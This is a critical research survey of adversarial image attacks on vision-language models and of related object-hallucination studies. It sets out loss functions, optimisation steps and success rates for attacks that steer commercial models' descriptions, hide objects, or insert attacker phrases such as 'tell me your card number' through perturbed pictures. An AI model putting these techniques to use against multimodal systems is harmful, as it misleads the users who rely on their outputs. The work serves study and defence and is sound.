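Optimal transport has to assign all the mass, even for a cluster with no counterpart in the other picture. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) relax this rule for poorly matched clusters and vary the picture's brightness and colour balance during optimisation. They also retest the older attacks on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. The table shows success rates in percent.

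| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 34.0 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 58.1 | 82.2 |
| Average of six commercial models | 34.8 | 39.7 | 75.0 |

In August 2026 tests on five more recent models, the new attack succeeded on 56% to 61% of pictures with three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% with Claude Opus 5 and 81% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

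Both additions seem to matter. On a subset of 100 pairs, average success was 85.5% with the full attack, 69.2% without patch matching and 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes. The subset must be easier than the full set of 1,000 pairs, since two rival attacks also did about ten points better on it. The paper also gives a proof that, under certain conditions, optimal transport transfers better than spreading the mass evenly. But the proof assumes most of what needed explaining, namely that correctly paired clusters push the target model in the right direction and wrongly paired ones push it the other way.

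### Changing one object and keeping the rest

M-Attack replaces the meaning of the whole picture. An attacker may prefer to change only one object, such as a dog into a cat, because an otherwise correct description is harder to doubt. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-Attack* that earlier attacks are bad at changing single objects because they target the encoder's final patch features, which mix information from the whole picture.

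The mixing comes from attention, which combines the value vectors of all patches. If a patch on the dog gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to the grass, its output comes mostly from the grass. An attack that pushes this output towards "cat" therefore also pushes on the grass patches. The dog patch's value vector is computed only from that patch's state, before this layer mixes it with the others, so an attacker can use it to target the patch more locally.

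However, V-Attack takes its value vectors from the encoder's last layer, after every earlier layer has already mixed the patches, so how local the values are has to be measured. Nie and colleagues found that a few entries dominate the final patch features, and that the same entries are large in the vector for the whole picture. These entries are much weaker in the value vectors. Values also matched words better. The highest similarity between any patch and the word "dog" was 0.28 with values and 0.22 with patch features, and the value map showed the animal more clearly.

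V-Attack repeats four steps 200 times:

1. Extract: crop the picture at random and collect the value vectors from the last layer of each surrogate encoder.
2. Refine: apply attention among the value vectors themselves, to strengthen what related patches have in common.
3. Locate: compute each vector's similarity to the source word, such as "dog", and keep the patches above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarity.
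4. Shift: change the pixels so that the kept patches become less similar to "dog" and more similar to "cat".

If patch similarities to "dog" range from 0.05 to 0.33, the midpoint is 0.19, and only patches above it enter the loss. The attack neither targets nor constrains the other patches, and it may alter any pixel in the image.

The researchers tested 300 MSCOCO pictures on three open models and GPT-4o. An answer scored 1 if it named only the new object, 0 if it named only the old one, and 0.5 if it named both or neither. V-Attack averaged 0.567 for captions and 0.560 for questions about the object, compared with 0.450 and 0.411 for M-Attack. On GPT-5 it scored 0.534 and 0.405, and on Claude 4 0.263 and 0.217.

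An attack that made every answer too vague to name either object would score 0.5, even though the paper calls these averages success rates. Still, an average above 0.5 means that full successes outnumbered full failures. On every model tested, V-Attack also beat an otherwise identical attack on patch features, which is good evidence that values are the better target.

The score doesn't measure whether the caption still describes the rest of the scene correctly, though. One published caption places an apple beside a black office telephone on a desk, but the paper doesn't report how often such details stay correct.

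Cao and colleagues did measure this, with an attack that goes through the Q-Former, the connection layer that BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use to compress a picture into 32 vectors. The attack moves the vectors towards the target answer and adds a penalty if any of the 29 vectors least related to that answer drift from their original values. For each of 1,065 pictures, they asked one question whose answer the attack was meant to change and one about an unrelated part of the scene. The models had answered both correctly before the attack.

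With BLIP-2, the attack changed the first answer as intended in 83.3% of cases, and the second, unrelated answer stayed correct in 85.2%. Without the penalty, 80.6% of the second answers stayed correct. Chain-of-Attack, an earlier method that matches features of the whole picture, changed the first answer in 81.7% of cases, but only 60.9% of the second answers stayed correct.

### Optimising through the encoder alone

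In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026), Zini, Addad and Kapusta measured what an attacker saves by leaving out the language model. Like Kim and colleagues' universal perturbation, their attack uses only the target model's vision encoder, which held 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four models they tested. The targeted version minimises the mean squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the altered picture and a target picture. The untargeted version maximises the difference between the outputs for the altered picture and the original. It starts with a little random noise because the gradient is zero when the two pictures are identical.

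On a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, the attack used 13% to 16% of it, compared with 44% to 47% when the gradient passed through the whole model. On Qwen2.5-VL the attack took about 100 seconds, while optimising through the whole model took more than 20 minutes and still failed. The memory saving follows from the design. The time comparison is less certain, because VMA optimised through whole models, including the earlier Qwen2-VL, and succeeded about 90% of the time. A better optimiser might have reduced the difference in time.

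With a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the untargeted attack changed the meaning of the description for at least 93% of pictures on every model. The targeted attack produced the chosen description for 41% of pictures on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. With four times the budget, the targeted attack still succeeded on no more than 46% of pictures on any model.

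### Disturbance and insertion

An attack can thus make an answer wrong much more easily than it can make the answer include specific content. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) built a test around this difference. They argue that many published success rates count any changed answer as a success, even if the attacker's content never appears.

Their attack first optimises an image so that a group of open models responds with a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com", whichever of 60 harmless questions the user asks. This image doesn't look like a photograph. The attack then passes it through AnyAttack, a network trained to turn any image into faint noise, and adds that noise, limited to 16/255, to an ordinary picture.

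The experiment combined seven phrases, seven pictures, fifteen questions and three groups of models, which contained two, three and four models. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer for the clean picture and one for the altered picture. A program counted the answer for the altered picture as disturbed if its text was less than 85% similar to the answer for the clean picture. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged how far the meaning had changed and whether any of the attacker's content had appeared.

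| Model | Pairs | Text changed (program) | Meaning changed (judge) | Any target content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.91% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.95% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% |

The attack disturbed two thirds of the answers by the program's count and nearly half by the judge's. It inserted content related to the target phrase in 50 answers and the phrase itself in two. The overall disturbance rate doesn't match any single model's, because it averages three models near 100% with BLIP-2 at zero. Excluding BLIP-2, the judge found a changed meaning in 70% of answers and target content in 1.1%.

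The insertion figure seems reliable because a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled 110 pairs and agreed well with the first (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The paper calls this second judge a human labeller. The disturbance figure is harder to interpret because the main results have no comparison with random noise, which might also change the wording of many answers.

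Insertion is not always this rare. VMA and *Attention Hijacking* produced exact sentences most of the time because they optimised the final picture directly on the model they attacked. VisInject passes the phrase through a network that was never trained to preserve wording, and Liu and Lao acknowledge that this step erases details. Their low rate applies to one two-stage attack, but disturbance and insertion need to be counted separately in general.

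BLIP-2's answers did not change in any of the 2,205 pairs, even though BLIP-2 was among the models used to optimise the first image. Liu and Lao give three possible reasons: AnyAttack's noise may not suit a model with a Q-Former, shrinking the picture to BLIP-2's input size and compressing it to 32 vectors may remove the noise, or the other models may have dominated the optimisation. They suggest a Q-Former might serve as a defence, but they didn't run the obvious test of showing BLIP-2 the first image directly.

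BLIP-2 is unlikely to be immune in general, because Cao and colleagues' attack, at half the budget, made a larger version of it give the chosen caption for 87% of pictures. They used BLIP-2's own encoder, so a well-aimed perturbation can get through the Q-Former. A count of exactly zero is also strange because random noise changed the hallucination rate of InstructBLIP, which also has a Q-Former. A fault in the test software could also produce a count of zero.

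### How these attacks compare with attacks on attention

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker chooses | Transfer to other models | Control over content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink attack | Weights of a surrogate | Nothing beyond picture and prompt | Small rises in hallucination, including on commercial models | None | Rated fluent |
| *Attention Hijacking* | Weights of the target | A response | Little | Exact sentence | That of the chosen response |
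| VMA | Weights of the target | A response | Poor | Exact sentence | That of the chosen response, even random tokens |
| M-Attack, FOA-Attack | Open encoders | A target picture | Good, including commercial models | Main subject, few details | Not measured |
| V-Attack | Open encoders | An object and its replacement | Moderate, including commercial models | One object | Fluent in published examples |
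| Encoder-only, untargeted | The target's encoder | Nothing beyond the picture | Not tested | None | Not measured |

An attack's objective does not by itself determine how well it transfers. Kwak and colleagues used attention to choose image regions but optimised the images to match CLIP features, and these images also transferred to commercial models. The attacks that transfer best all optimise against several encoders at once, while VMA and *Attention Hijacking* optimise against a single complete model.

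The sink attack raised the share of hallucinated sentences by about four percentage points, while VMA's "hallucination" rate approached 100%. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that VMA is many times better at causing hallucination. VMA's figure is how often a model gave the false answer that the attacker had chosen, whereas the sink attack's figure is the increase in false statements that the attacker had not chosen. A model that outputs an attacker's false caption may be no more likely than before to add nonexistent objects on its own.

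Feature attacks could cause both kinds of error at once. When GPT-4o's caption matches only some of a target's keywords, the remaining details may come from the original picture, or the model may have made them up. VisInject has an example of made-up details. The attacker's phrase was "tell me your card number" and the picture was a scanned shipping bill. DeepSeek-VL described a payment receipt with an account number, a bank name and an account holder, none of which the attacker had spelled out. To measure how often this happens, a study would have to count the objects in each answer that appear in neither the original picture nor the target, and none of these studies reports such a count.

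## Hiding an object, and the invented objects that follow

The attacks described so far put something false into an answer. Someone who shares a photograph may instead want to alter it so that models leave out one thing, such as a face, and describe the rest as usual. Two studies have built attacks that do this. The more recent one argues that the earlier attack makes models invent objects because it leaves a gap in the model's internal representation of the picture, and that filling the gap with background prevents this. Its example captions fit the argument, but its main measurements give it little support, and other experiments have found that small gaps can reduce hallucination.

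### VIP: weakening the object's patches

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP* (short for Visual Information Protection), ask the user to draw a box around the object to be hidden. The attack then alters the picture using only the model's vision encoder. What a patch passes on to other patches is its value vector multiplied by an attention weight, and VIP shrinks both. It minimises

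Σ A(i, j) + λ Σ ‖v(j)‖

where j runs over the patches in the box and i over all patches in the picture. A(i, j) is the weight that patch i gives to patch j, and ‖v(j)‖ is the length of patch j's value vector. If a patch in the box has a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 2, it contributes a vector of length 0.6. Cutting the weight to 0.05 and the length to 0.5 reduces the contribution to 0.025.

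The attack sums these terms over the first layer of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, or the first 24 layers for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Including deeper layers makes the attack less effective. With 32 layers, BLIP-2 still recognised 65.4% of the objects, compared with 6.1% with 24. The researchers suggest that in the deeper layers each token mixes information from many patches, so the tokens inside the box no longer represent the object.

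The test of VIP used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the question "Is there any [label] in the image?" The models had recognised every object before the attack. Afterwards, LLaVA-1.5 recognised 1.7% of them, BLIP-2 6.1% and InstructBLIP 10.5%. The attention and value terms both helped, but their effects varied by model. On LLaVA-1.5, the attention term alone left 7.0% of objects recognisable and the value term alone left 58.3%. On InstructBLIP, the value term alone did about as well as the two together.

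The boxes that VIP hid covered 62% to 63% of the picture on average, which makes it hard to judge how well the attack preserved the rest. The researchers compared captions from before and after the attack using the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors, which was 0.51 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.30 for the other two models. They call these scores high. The scores are higher than those of a rival attack, but a faithful caption of only the visible part might also differ a lot from the original, and the study has no such caption for comparison.

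The main tests also put no limit on how far a pixel could change. When changes were limited to 20/255 per pixel, BLIP-2 still recognised 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%. Neither this study nor the later one tests whether a picture altered for one model also hides the object from another. That matters for privacy because people who post photographs can't know which model will be used on them. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, describe the threat as someone who collects photographs from the web and uses a model to extract personal details.

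### BCR: making the object look like background

Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, propose background-consistent re-encoding (BCR). It also needs a box and the target's vision encoder, but instead of weakening the object's patches it makes their features resemble those of the background. The total loss is

L = Σ (L_stat + L_dict + L_pres) + 0.001 · L_tv

where the sum runs over four of the encoder's later layers, such as layers 21 to 24 for LLaVA-1.5.

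The first term, statistical alignment, compares the object's patches with the background patches as groups:

L_stat = ‖μ_object − μ_background‖² + ‖σ_object − σ_background‖²

Here μ is the average of each feature and σ its standard deviation. The term is zero when both groups have the same average and spread. Two groups can match in this way and still contain different things, so the second term looks at each object patch z separately. It builds a blend ẑ of background patches, giving more weight to those most similar to z, and measures how far z is from the blend:

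L_dict = average of ‖z − ẑ‖² over the object's patches

Suppose there are only two background patches, with features (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the object's patch is (3, 3). The object's patch is equally similar to both, so the blend is their average, (2, 2), and the loss is 1² + 1² = 2. In practice, the weights are a softmax of dot products divided by 0.07. If one patch's dot product is just 0.07 higher than another's, its weight is 2.7 times as large, so the blend will often be close to a single background patch.

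The third term keeps the background as it was:

L_pres = average of ‖z_altered − z_original‖² over the background patches

The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in the box, which encourages smooth changes.

Guesmi and Shafique tested BCR on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an unstated number from MSCOCO. They had each model describe the picture before and after the attack, extracted the objects named in both captions, and calculated three scores:

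- Concealment is the share of pictures where the first caption names the target and the second does not.
- Preservation is the share of objects in the first caption that are also in the second.
- The grounded hallucination rate is the share of objects in the second caption that are new and that GLIP, a separate object detector, cannot find in the altered picture.

| Pictures and model | VIP: concealment | VIP: preservation | VIP: hallucination | BCR: concealment | BCR: preservation | BCR: hallucination |
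|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, InstructBLIP | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, BLIP-2 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| MSCOCO, InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| MSCOCO, BLIP-2 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| MSCOCO, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

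On ImageNet, the two attacks hid about the same share of objects, but BCR's hallucination rate was less than half VIP's. On MSCOCO, BCR did better on all three scores.

### The fire hydrant and the sea urchin

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a person with pigeons and a park bench. VIP hid the person from InstructBLIP, but the new caption mentioned a fire hydrant and described the scene as an abstract painting. With BCR, the caption left out the person and kept the pigeons and the bench.

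Guesmi and Shafique attribute the difference to the gap that VIP leaves, not to the object's absence. In their account, a model learns from pictures whose visual tokens form a coherent whole, so it did not see regions with almost no signal in training. VIP creates such a region, and the language model fills it with whatever objects its priors suggest. BCR leaves ordinary background there, so nothing seems to be missing.

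The words "abstract painting" suggest that the fire hydrant may have come from VIP disturbing the whole picture rather than from the gap left by hiding the person. When feature attacks on commercial models failed, the captions also often contained words like "abstract", apparently because the models were describing the perturbation.

In a second example, set on a coral reef, VIP led InstructBLIP to describe fireworks, while BCR led it to report a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. The image contained no sea urchin, but the researchers count this as a substitution that fits the scene rather than a hallucination. They list such substitutions among BCR's limitations, along with cases where the model reports a small object, such as a tie, as nearby clothing. Because the paper's title includes "hallucination-free", the researchers should arguably count these substitutions as errors.

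### A hallucination rate that mirrors preservation

The main table covers four ways of hiding an object, tested on three models and two sets of pictures. In 23 of these 24 cases, preservation and the hallucination rate add up to exactly 1, although their definitions don't require it. Suppose the first caption names a person, a bench and pigeons, and the second names only the bench and the pigeons. Preservation is 2/3 and the hallucination rate is 0. The sum reaches 1 only if the second caption also adds something false, such as a fire hydrant, which makes the hallucination rate 1/3.

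If the figures follow the definitions, the models replaced practically every lost object with an invented one, under BCR as well as VIP. That would contradict the claim that BCR leaves the model with nothing to fill in. It seems more likely that the published hallucination rate is simply 1 minus the preservation score. Either way, the rate adds almost no independent evidence. The exception is VIP on LLaVA-1.5 with ImageNet, where the two scores add up to 1.10. This case also has the largest gap between the attacks, 0.48 for VIP against 0.14 for BCR, and the claim that BCR reduces hallucination by up to three times comes from that gap. If the VIP rate were 0.38, the two scores would add up to 1, and the largest reduction would be about 2.9 times, on MSCOCO.

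The preservation scores are puzzling too. Hiding an object removes it from the caption, so a caption that named k objects can keep at most (k − 1)/k of them. BCR hid 95% of the targets from BLIP-2 on ImageNet and still preserved 83% of objects. Even if BCR removed only the targets, the original captions must have named between five and six objects on average to give that score, but BLIP-2 tends to write one short sentence. The abstract refers to preserving "non-target objects", so the researchers may have left the target out of the count, but their formula includes it.

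Without an attack, the table gives every model a hallucination rate of zero, because the rate counts only new objects and the two captions are the same. The models may still have invented objects, since LLaVA-1.5 does so in nearly half of its long captions of unaltered pictures. If an invented object remains in the caption after the attack, Guesmi and Shafique's scores count it as successfully preserved.

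GLIP adds its own bias because it searches the altered picture. If an attack blurs a real object until GLIP cannot find it, a new and correct mention of that object in the caption is marked as hallucinated. Running GLIP on the original picture would avoid this.

Two smaller experiments on InstructBLIP raise further doubts. One removes parts of BCR's loss to see what each contributes, and it reports a hallucination rate of 0.08 for the full method, where the main table has 0.19 for ImageNet. Concealment and preservation are nearly the same in both. (In three of this experiment's five rows, preservation and hallucination add up to the concealment score instead of 1, which is just as hard to explain.) The other experiment applies BCR at different depths of the encoder:

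| Layers | Concealment | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Late | 0.91 | 0.18 |

According to the original table's caption, hallucination is lower at later layers, but the table's figures rise. As BCR hides more objects, the models hallucinate more objects, even though BCR is supposed to leave no gap. If these figures are right, they suggest that the absence of an object does contribute to hallucination.

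### Was the comparison with VIP fair?

Guesmi and Shafique gave both attacks a perturbation budget of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 51/255, or about six times the 8/255 common in other studies. BCR may use little of this budget, since its images score 0.94 to 0.96 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical.

VIP, however, was designed to run without a fixed budget, and Brachemi Meftah and colleagues had already found that a budget of 0.2 makes it worse. For InstructBLIP, SSIM fell from 0.864 to 0.638, and the similarity of captions before and after the attack fell from 0.30 to 0.18. They explain that a uniform budget produces poorer solutions, with changes that show up in flat areas like sky. The comparison therefore uses a setting in which VIP is known to damage the rest of the picture, and that damage could raise hallucination with or without a gap.

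Guesmi and Shafique also report an SSIM of 0.804 for VIP on BLIP-2, the same figure the earlier paper gives for that budget. Most other entries in their table have two decimal places, so they may have copied this one instead of measuring it.

The two attacks differ in more than the gap, because only BCR has a term that protects the background. BCR could therefore cause fewer false statements because it leaves more of the picture intact. In the experiment that removes parts of the loss, the researchers report that hallucination rose substantially without either statistical alignment or the blend term. This is the paper's best evidence for their explanation, but it comes from the table whose figures disagree with the main results.

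### Gaps that remove invented objects

*EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of deliberate gaps in the visual input, using 200 MSCOCO pictures on which LLaVA-1.5 consistently hallucinated. For each invented object, it found the five visual tokens that the object's word attended to most and replaced them with zeros. This removed 74.2% of the invented objects.

They also tried filling the same positions with other content. Using a neighbouring token, an approach similar to BCR, removed 61.3% of the invented objects, and using the picture's average token removed 66.7%. Under the gap-based explanation, the neighbouring token should have removed more. Part of the drop may have come from choosing pictures where the model was already wrong, but that applies to every filling. On 500 randomly chosen pictures, the full method lowered the share of captions with an invented object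 from 49.6% to 38.8%, so new inventions didn't cancel out the gain.

Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, intervened inside the vision encoder, as VIP does. They added a small adversarial perturbation to find the tokens whose features changed most, then blocked attention to those tokens in the encoder's middle layers, which significantly reduced hallucination. One of their examples of hallucination is a fire hydrant that Shikra added to an unaltered picture.

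These experiments show that suppressing part of a picture doesn't in itself make models invent things, but they don't rule out that larger gaps do. Che and colleagues' method zeroed about 9 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, while VIP's boxes covered well over half the picture. Both methods in these experiments also suppressed tokens that were likely to mislead the model, whereas VIP suppresses good evidence of a real object.

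When a model names an object that isn't in the image, it may be misreading what remains of the hidden object rather than filling in for missing evidence. When Guesmi and Shafique blurred or masked chickens beside a fence, the model reported dogs or cows. A blurred chicken can still look like some kind of animal. Similarly, when Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suppressed only the value vectors on LLaVA-1.5, the object became blurred and the model named a related one, as with a lionfish and a sea anemone.

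Models can also report an absent object because the rest of the scene suggests it. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) tests whether an invented object comes from uncertain visual evidence or from context by masking the image region that the object's word attends to. If the object disappears from the new answer, the method attributes it to uncertain visual evidence, and if it stays, to context. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used an image editor to remove essential parts of objects and found that models often reported the missing part as visible. These edits were not adversarial attacks, although editing can leave traces.

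### A cleaner test

Separating these explanations requires pictures in which the object is truly absent. Ideally, a photographer would take each scene twice, with and without the object. Using software to remove the object and fill in the background takes less work, and *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this to check whether a model still reports a removed object from context alone. But *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) found that even a convincing fill can make a captioning model replace one object with another in its caption.

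Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, hid objects without leaving an unusual region. They first covered each object with noise and dropped any picture where the model still recognised it, so that context could not explain the answers. They then replaced the object's visual tokens with the average token from 50,000 other pictures. Replacing only the object's own tokens made LLaVA-1.5 stop mentioning it in 33% of descriptions. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well raised this to 72%, so the patches around an object also carry information about it. BCR treats those patches as background to preserve.

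The same pictures could then go through several versions of one attack, with the same box, budget and protection for the background. The versions would differ only in the content of the hidden region, which would be close to zero, the average token, or features from nearby background. They would have to be compared at equal concealment, since hiding more objects may itself raise hallucination. Annotators would see the original picture without knowing which attack produced the caption, and would count every false object, including those the model invents without an attack. If gaps cause the model to invent objects, the near-zero version should produce the most false objects, and the background version should produce no more than the photograph without the object. If the object's absence is enough to cause invention, that photograph should produce about as many false objects as the attacks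 do.

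## Whether disturbed images push answers towards common training patterns

Guesmi and Shafique explained invented objects as a model filling a gap in the picture from its priors. More generally, any loss of visual detail might make a model rely more on its training data. It would then name objects that are common in that data, or that usually appear with whatever it can still see, and attacks on images would amplify dataset bias. Most of the evidence comes from random noise rather than attacks, and it gives this idea little support, since noise mainly makes models miss objects that are there. Published scores for optimised attacks allow a rough calculation for three models, and only one shows any sign of amplification.

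### The noise experiment behind contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, tested the idea by adding Gaussian noise to pictures in many small steps. Each step fades the picture slightly and adds a little noise:

next picture = √(1 − γ) · current picture + √γ · noise

After enough steps, nothing of the original is left.

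One of their pictures shows a black banana among colourful fruit. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell, and "yellow" and "green" became the more likely answers. Text about bananas usually calls them yellow or green, so the researchers attribute the change to the language prior.

Two further experiments concerned dataset bias. In the first, models were more likely to invent an object in noisy pictures if it was common in MSCOCO. The second covered three objects that often appear alongside a dining table, and models also invented these more often when the pictures were noisy. In an example without noise, a model asked to describe a painting of a dog in a chair added a dining table with a fork next to it. The researchers point out that dining tables and forks often accompany chairs.

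These results don't establish amplification. Li and colleagues had found that models also tend to hallucinate common objects in clear images. If noise doubled hallucinations of every kind, common objects would still be the most frequent. Amplification would mean that they make up a larger share of hallucinations in noisy images than in clear ones. Leng and colleagues also report that LLaVA-1.5's POPE performance dropped as noise increased. They interpret this as more hallucination, but a POPE score also drops when a model misses real objects.

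Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), assumes that noise brings out a model's biases, so it subtracts the noisy picture's word scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) · score with the clear picture − α · score with the noisy picture

Suppose α is 1, the value the researchers used, and the clear picture gives "surfboard" a score of 3 and "umbrella" 2.5. With the noisy picture, "surfboard" stays at 3 and "umbrella" drops to 1. The adjusted scores are 3 for "surfboard" and 4 for "umbrella", so "umbrella" wins because its score depended on the picture. To keep the subtraction from promoting absurd words, a cutoff removes any word whose probability with the clear picture is less than a tenth of the top word's.

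### Noise mostly makes the model say "no"

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested how LLaVA-1.5 answers when given only the noisy picture. They used POPE's random list for MSCOCO and its co-occurring list for GQA, another collection of photographs. The table gives their accuracy and share of "yes" answers, in percent. The last two columns can be calculated from these figures because half of the questions are about objects that are present.

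| Absent objects | Picture | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects recognised | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (MSCOCO) | Clear | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| Random (MSCOCO) | Noisy | 76.7 | 28.2 | 54.9 | 1.5 |
| Co-occurring (GQA) | Clear | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| Co-occurring (GQA) | Noisy | 71.5 | 41.3 | 62.8 | 19.8 |

The whole drop in accuracy came from missed objects. With noise, the model reported slightly fewer absent objects, even those that usually appear with the objects in the picture. This is close to a direct test of Leng and colleagues' premise, and the premise fails for yes/no questions. It still gets some support from the co-occurring list, where correct "yes" answers fell faster than false ones, so the false ones grew from 21% to 24% of all "yes" answers. On the random list, that share stayed at about 3%.

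In one example, LLaVA-1.5 counted four uncut fruits in a clear picture, then three, two and none after 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise. Yin and colleagues conclude that noise hides parts of the picture at random and the model answers from what remains. They call the answer "four" a hallucination in one place and correct in another, so the example can't be used to judge accuracy. The noise must have been weaker than Leng and colleagues' settings imply, because with their γ of 0.1, only 0.5% of the original contrast would remain after 100 steps, which is hardly enough to count the fruit.

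The effect of VCD itself supports the same conclusion. If noise raised the scores of absent but likely objects, VCD should make false "yes" answers rarer by subtracting the noisy scores. In Leng and colleagues' own results for LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO, false "yes" answers became more common. The precision and recall figures imply that the model wrongly reported 6% of randomly chosen absent objects without VCD and 8% with it. For co-occurring objects, the rate rose from 15% to 22%, and in Yin and colleagues' tests with greedy search, it rose from 9% to 21%.

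Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 1 with the clear picture. With α at 1, VCD's formula turns this into a "yes" only if "no" leads by more than 2 with the noisy picture. So for each new false "yes" under greedy search, noise had made the model less inclined to report the absent object.

For InstructBLIP, by contrast, VCD lowered the false "yes" rate by about the same amount for co-occurring objects (from 27% to 20%) as for random objects (from 18% to 10%), so it had no special effect on co-occurring objects.

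VCD still raises many POPE scores, and Yin and colleagues give two reasons unrelated to priors. The first is that LLaVA-1.5 answers "no" too often on MSCOCO, so almost any push towards "yes" raises its score. On the random list, adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible raised the 13-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2%, while VCD raised it to 89.2%.

The second reason is the cutoff, which often leaves only the top word when the program draws words at random, so the draw amounts to greedy search. On MSCOCO's co-occurring list, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 80.2% with plain sampling, 81.8% with the cutoff alone and 81.1% with full VCD. On the random list, however, the cutoff accounted for less than half of the gain, so Yin and colleagues overstate its role by crediting it with nearly all of the improvement. In their caption tests, VCD with greedy search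 raised the share of captions containing an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

### New inventions in captions of noisy pictures

A yes/no question names the object, but in a caption the model has to choose which objects to mention, which might favour common ones. Che and colleagues added noise to the 200 pictures from their token-zeroing experiments. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of the clear versions had included 284 objects that were not in the pictures.

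As the noise increased, the model invented fewer objects, mainly because its captions got shorter. After 100 steps, the vast majority of the invented objects were ones the model had not mentioned for the clear picture. After 300 steps, only 20% of the invented objects had also appeared in its caption for the clear picture.

Che and colleagues use these figures to estimate what causes hallucination. They argue that if an invented object changes when the visual information changes, its main cause is visual, such as a misleading colour, texture or shape. On this basis, they attribute 80% of invented objects mainly to visual causes. Their token-zeroing method, EAZY, could not remove 43% of the other 20%, so they attribute these objects, 8.6% of the total, to the language prior. They attribute the remaining 11.4% to other causes.

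The argument has a gap. Che and colleagues say that 300 steps of noise remove most of the visual information. A model that fell back on common objects at that point would also name new ones, as Leng and colleagues' theory predicts. Che and colleagues don't report whether the new objects were common in the training data or usually appear with something in the scene, so we can't tell if this happened. Their result is better evidence about the objects the model hallucinated before the noise was added. Most of those disappeared once noise covered the details of the picture, though some may have disappeared only because the captions were shorter.

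Clear pictures give more direct evidence that hallucinations can have visual causes. In layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5, the word for an invented object often attends to something that looks like that object. The word "television" attended to a microwave with a glass panel, and "laptop" to a black notebook on a desk. In a picture of a fruit stand, the model reported apples and oranges that weren't there. When the researchers converted the visual tokens of a papaya into words from the model's vocabulary, "apple" and "orange" were among the closest matches, so the model seems to have misread the papaya itself.

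In another example, the model invented a baseball glove while attending only to a baseball. Che and colleagues count this as a visual resemblance, but a ball looks little like a glove and very often appears with one, so co-occurrence seems the better explanation.

### Changing the company an object keeps

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of object co-occurrence by changing one object in a picture and leaving the rest intact, whereas noise damages the whole picture. The researchers started with 757 MSCOCO photographs. For each edit, the language model Gemini chose a replacement from objects that rarely appear with one of the other objects in the picture, and an image generator painted it in. The researchers discarded poor results by hand and kept 1,387 edited pictures.

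In their main example, a bear replaces a person on skis. The model then answers three kinds of question:

- Is there a pair of skis? The skis are still there but have lost their usual companion. If the model had relied on the person to recognise them, accuracy should fall.
- Is there a snowboard? There is none in either version, but snowboards often appear with people. If the person had prompted false "yes" answers, accuracy should rise.
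- Is there a bear? A model that relies on context may miss an animal in such an unlikely place.

Across nine models, accuracy on the first kind of question fell by an average of 4.1 points, from 1.8 for Qwen2.5-VL to 8.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the second kind it rose by an average of 2.7 points, mostly because Kimi-VL gained 10.2 and InternVL2.5 gained 7.1. The median gain was 1.1. The models missed the painted-in object in 7% to 29% of cases.

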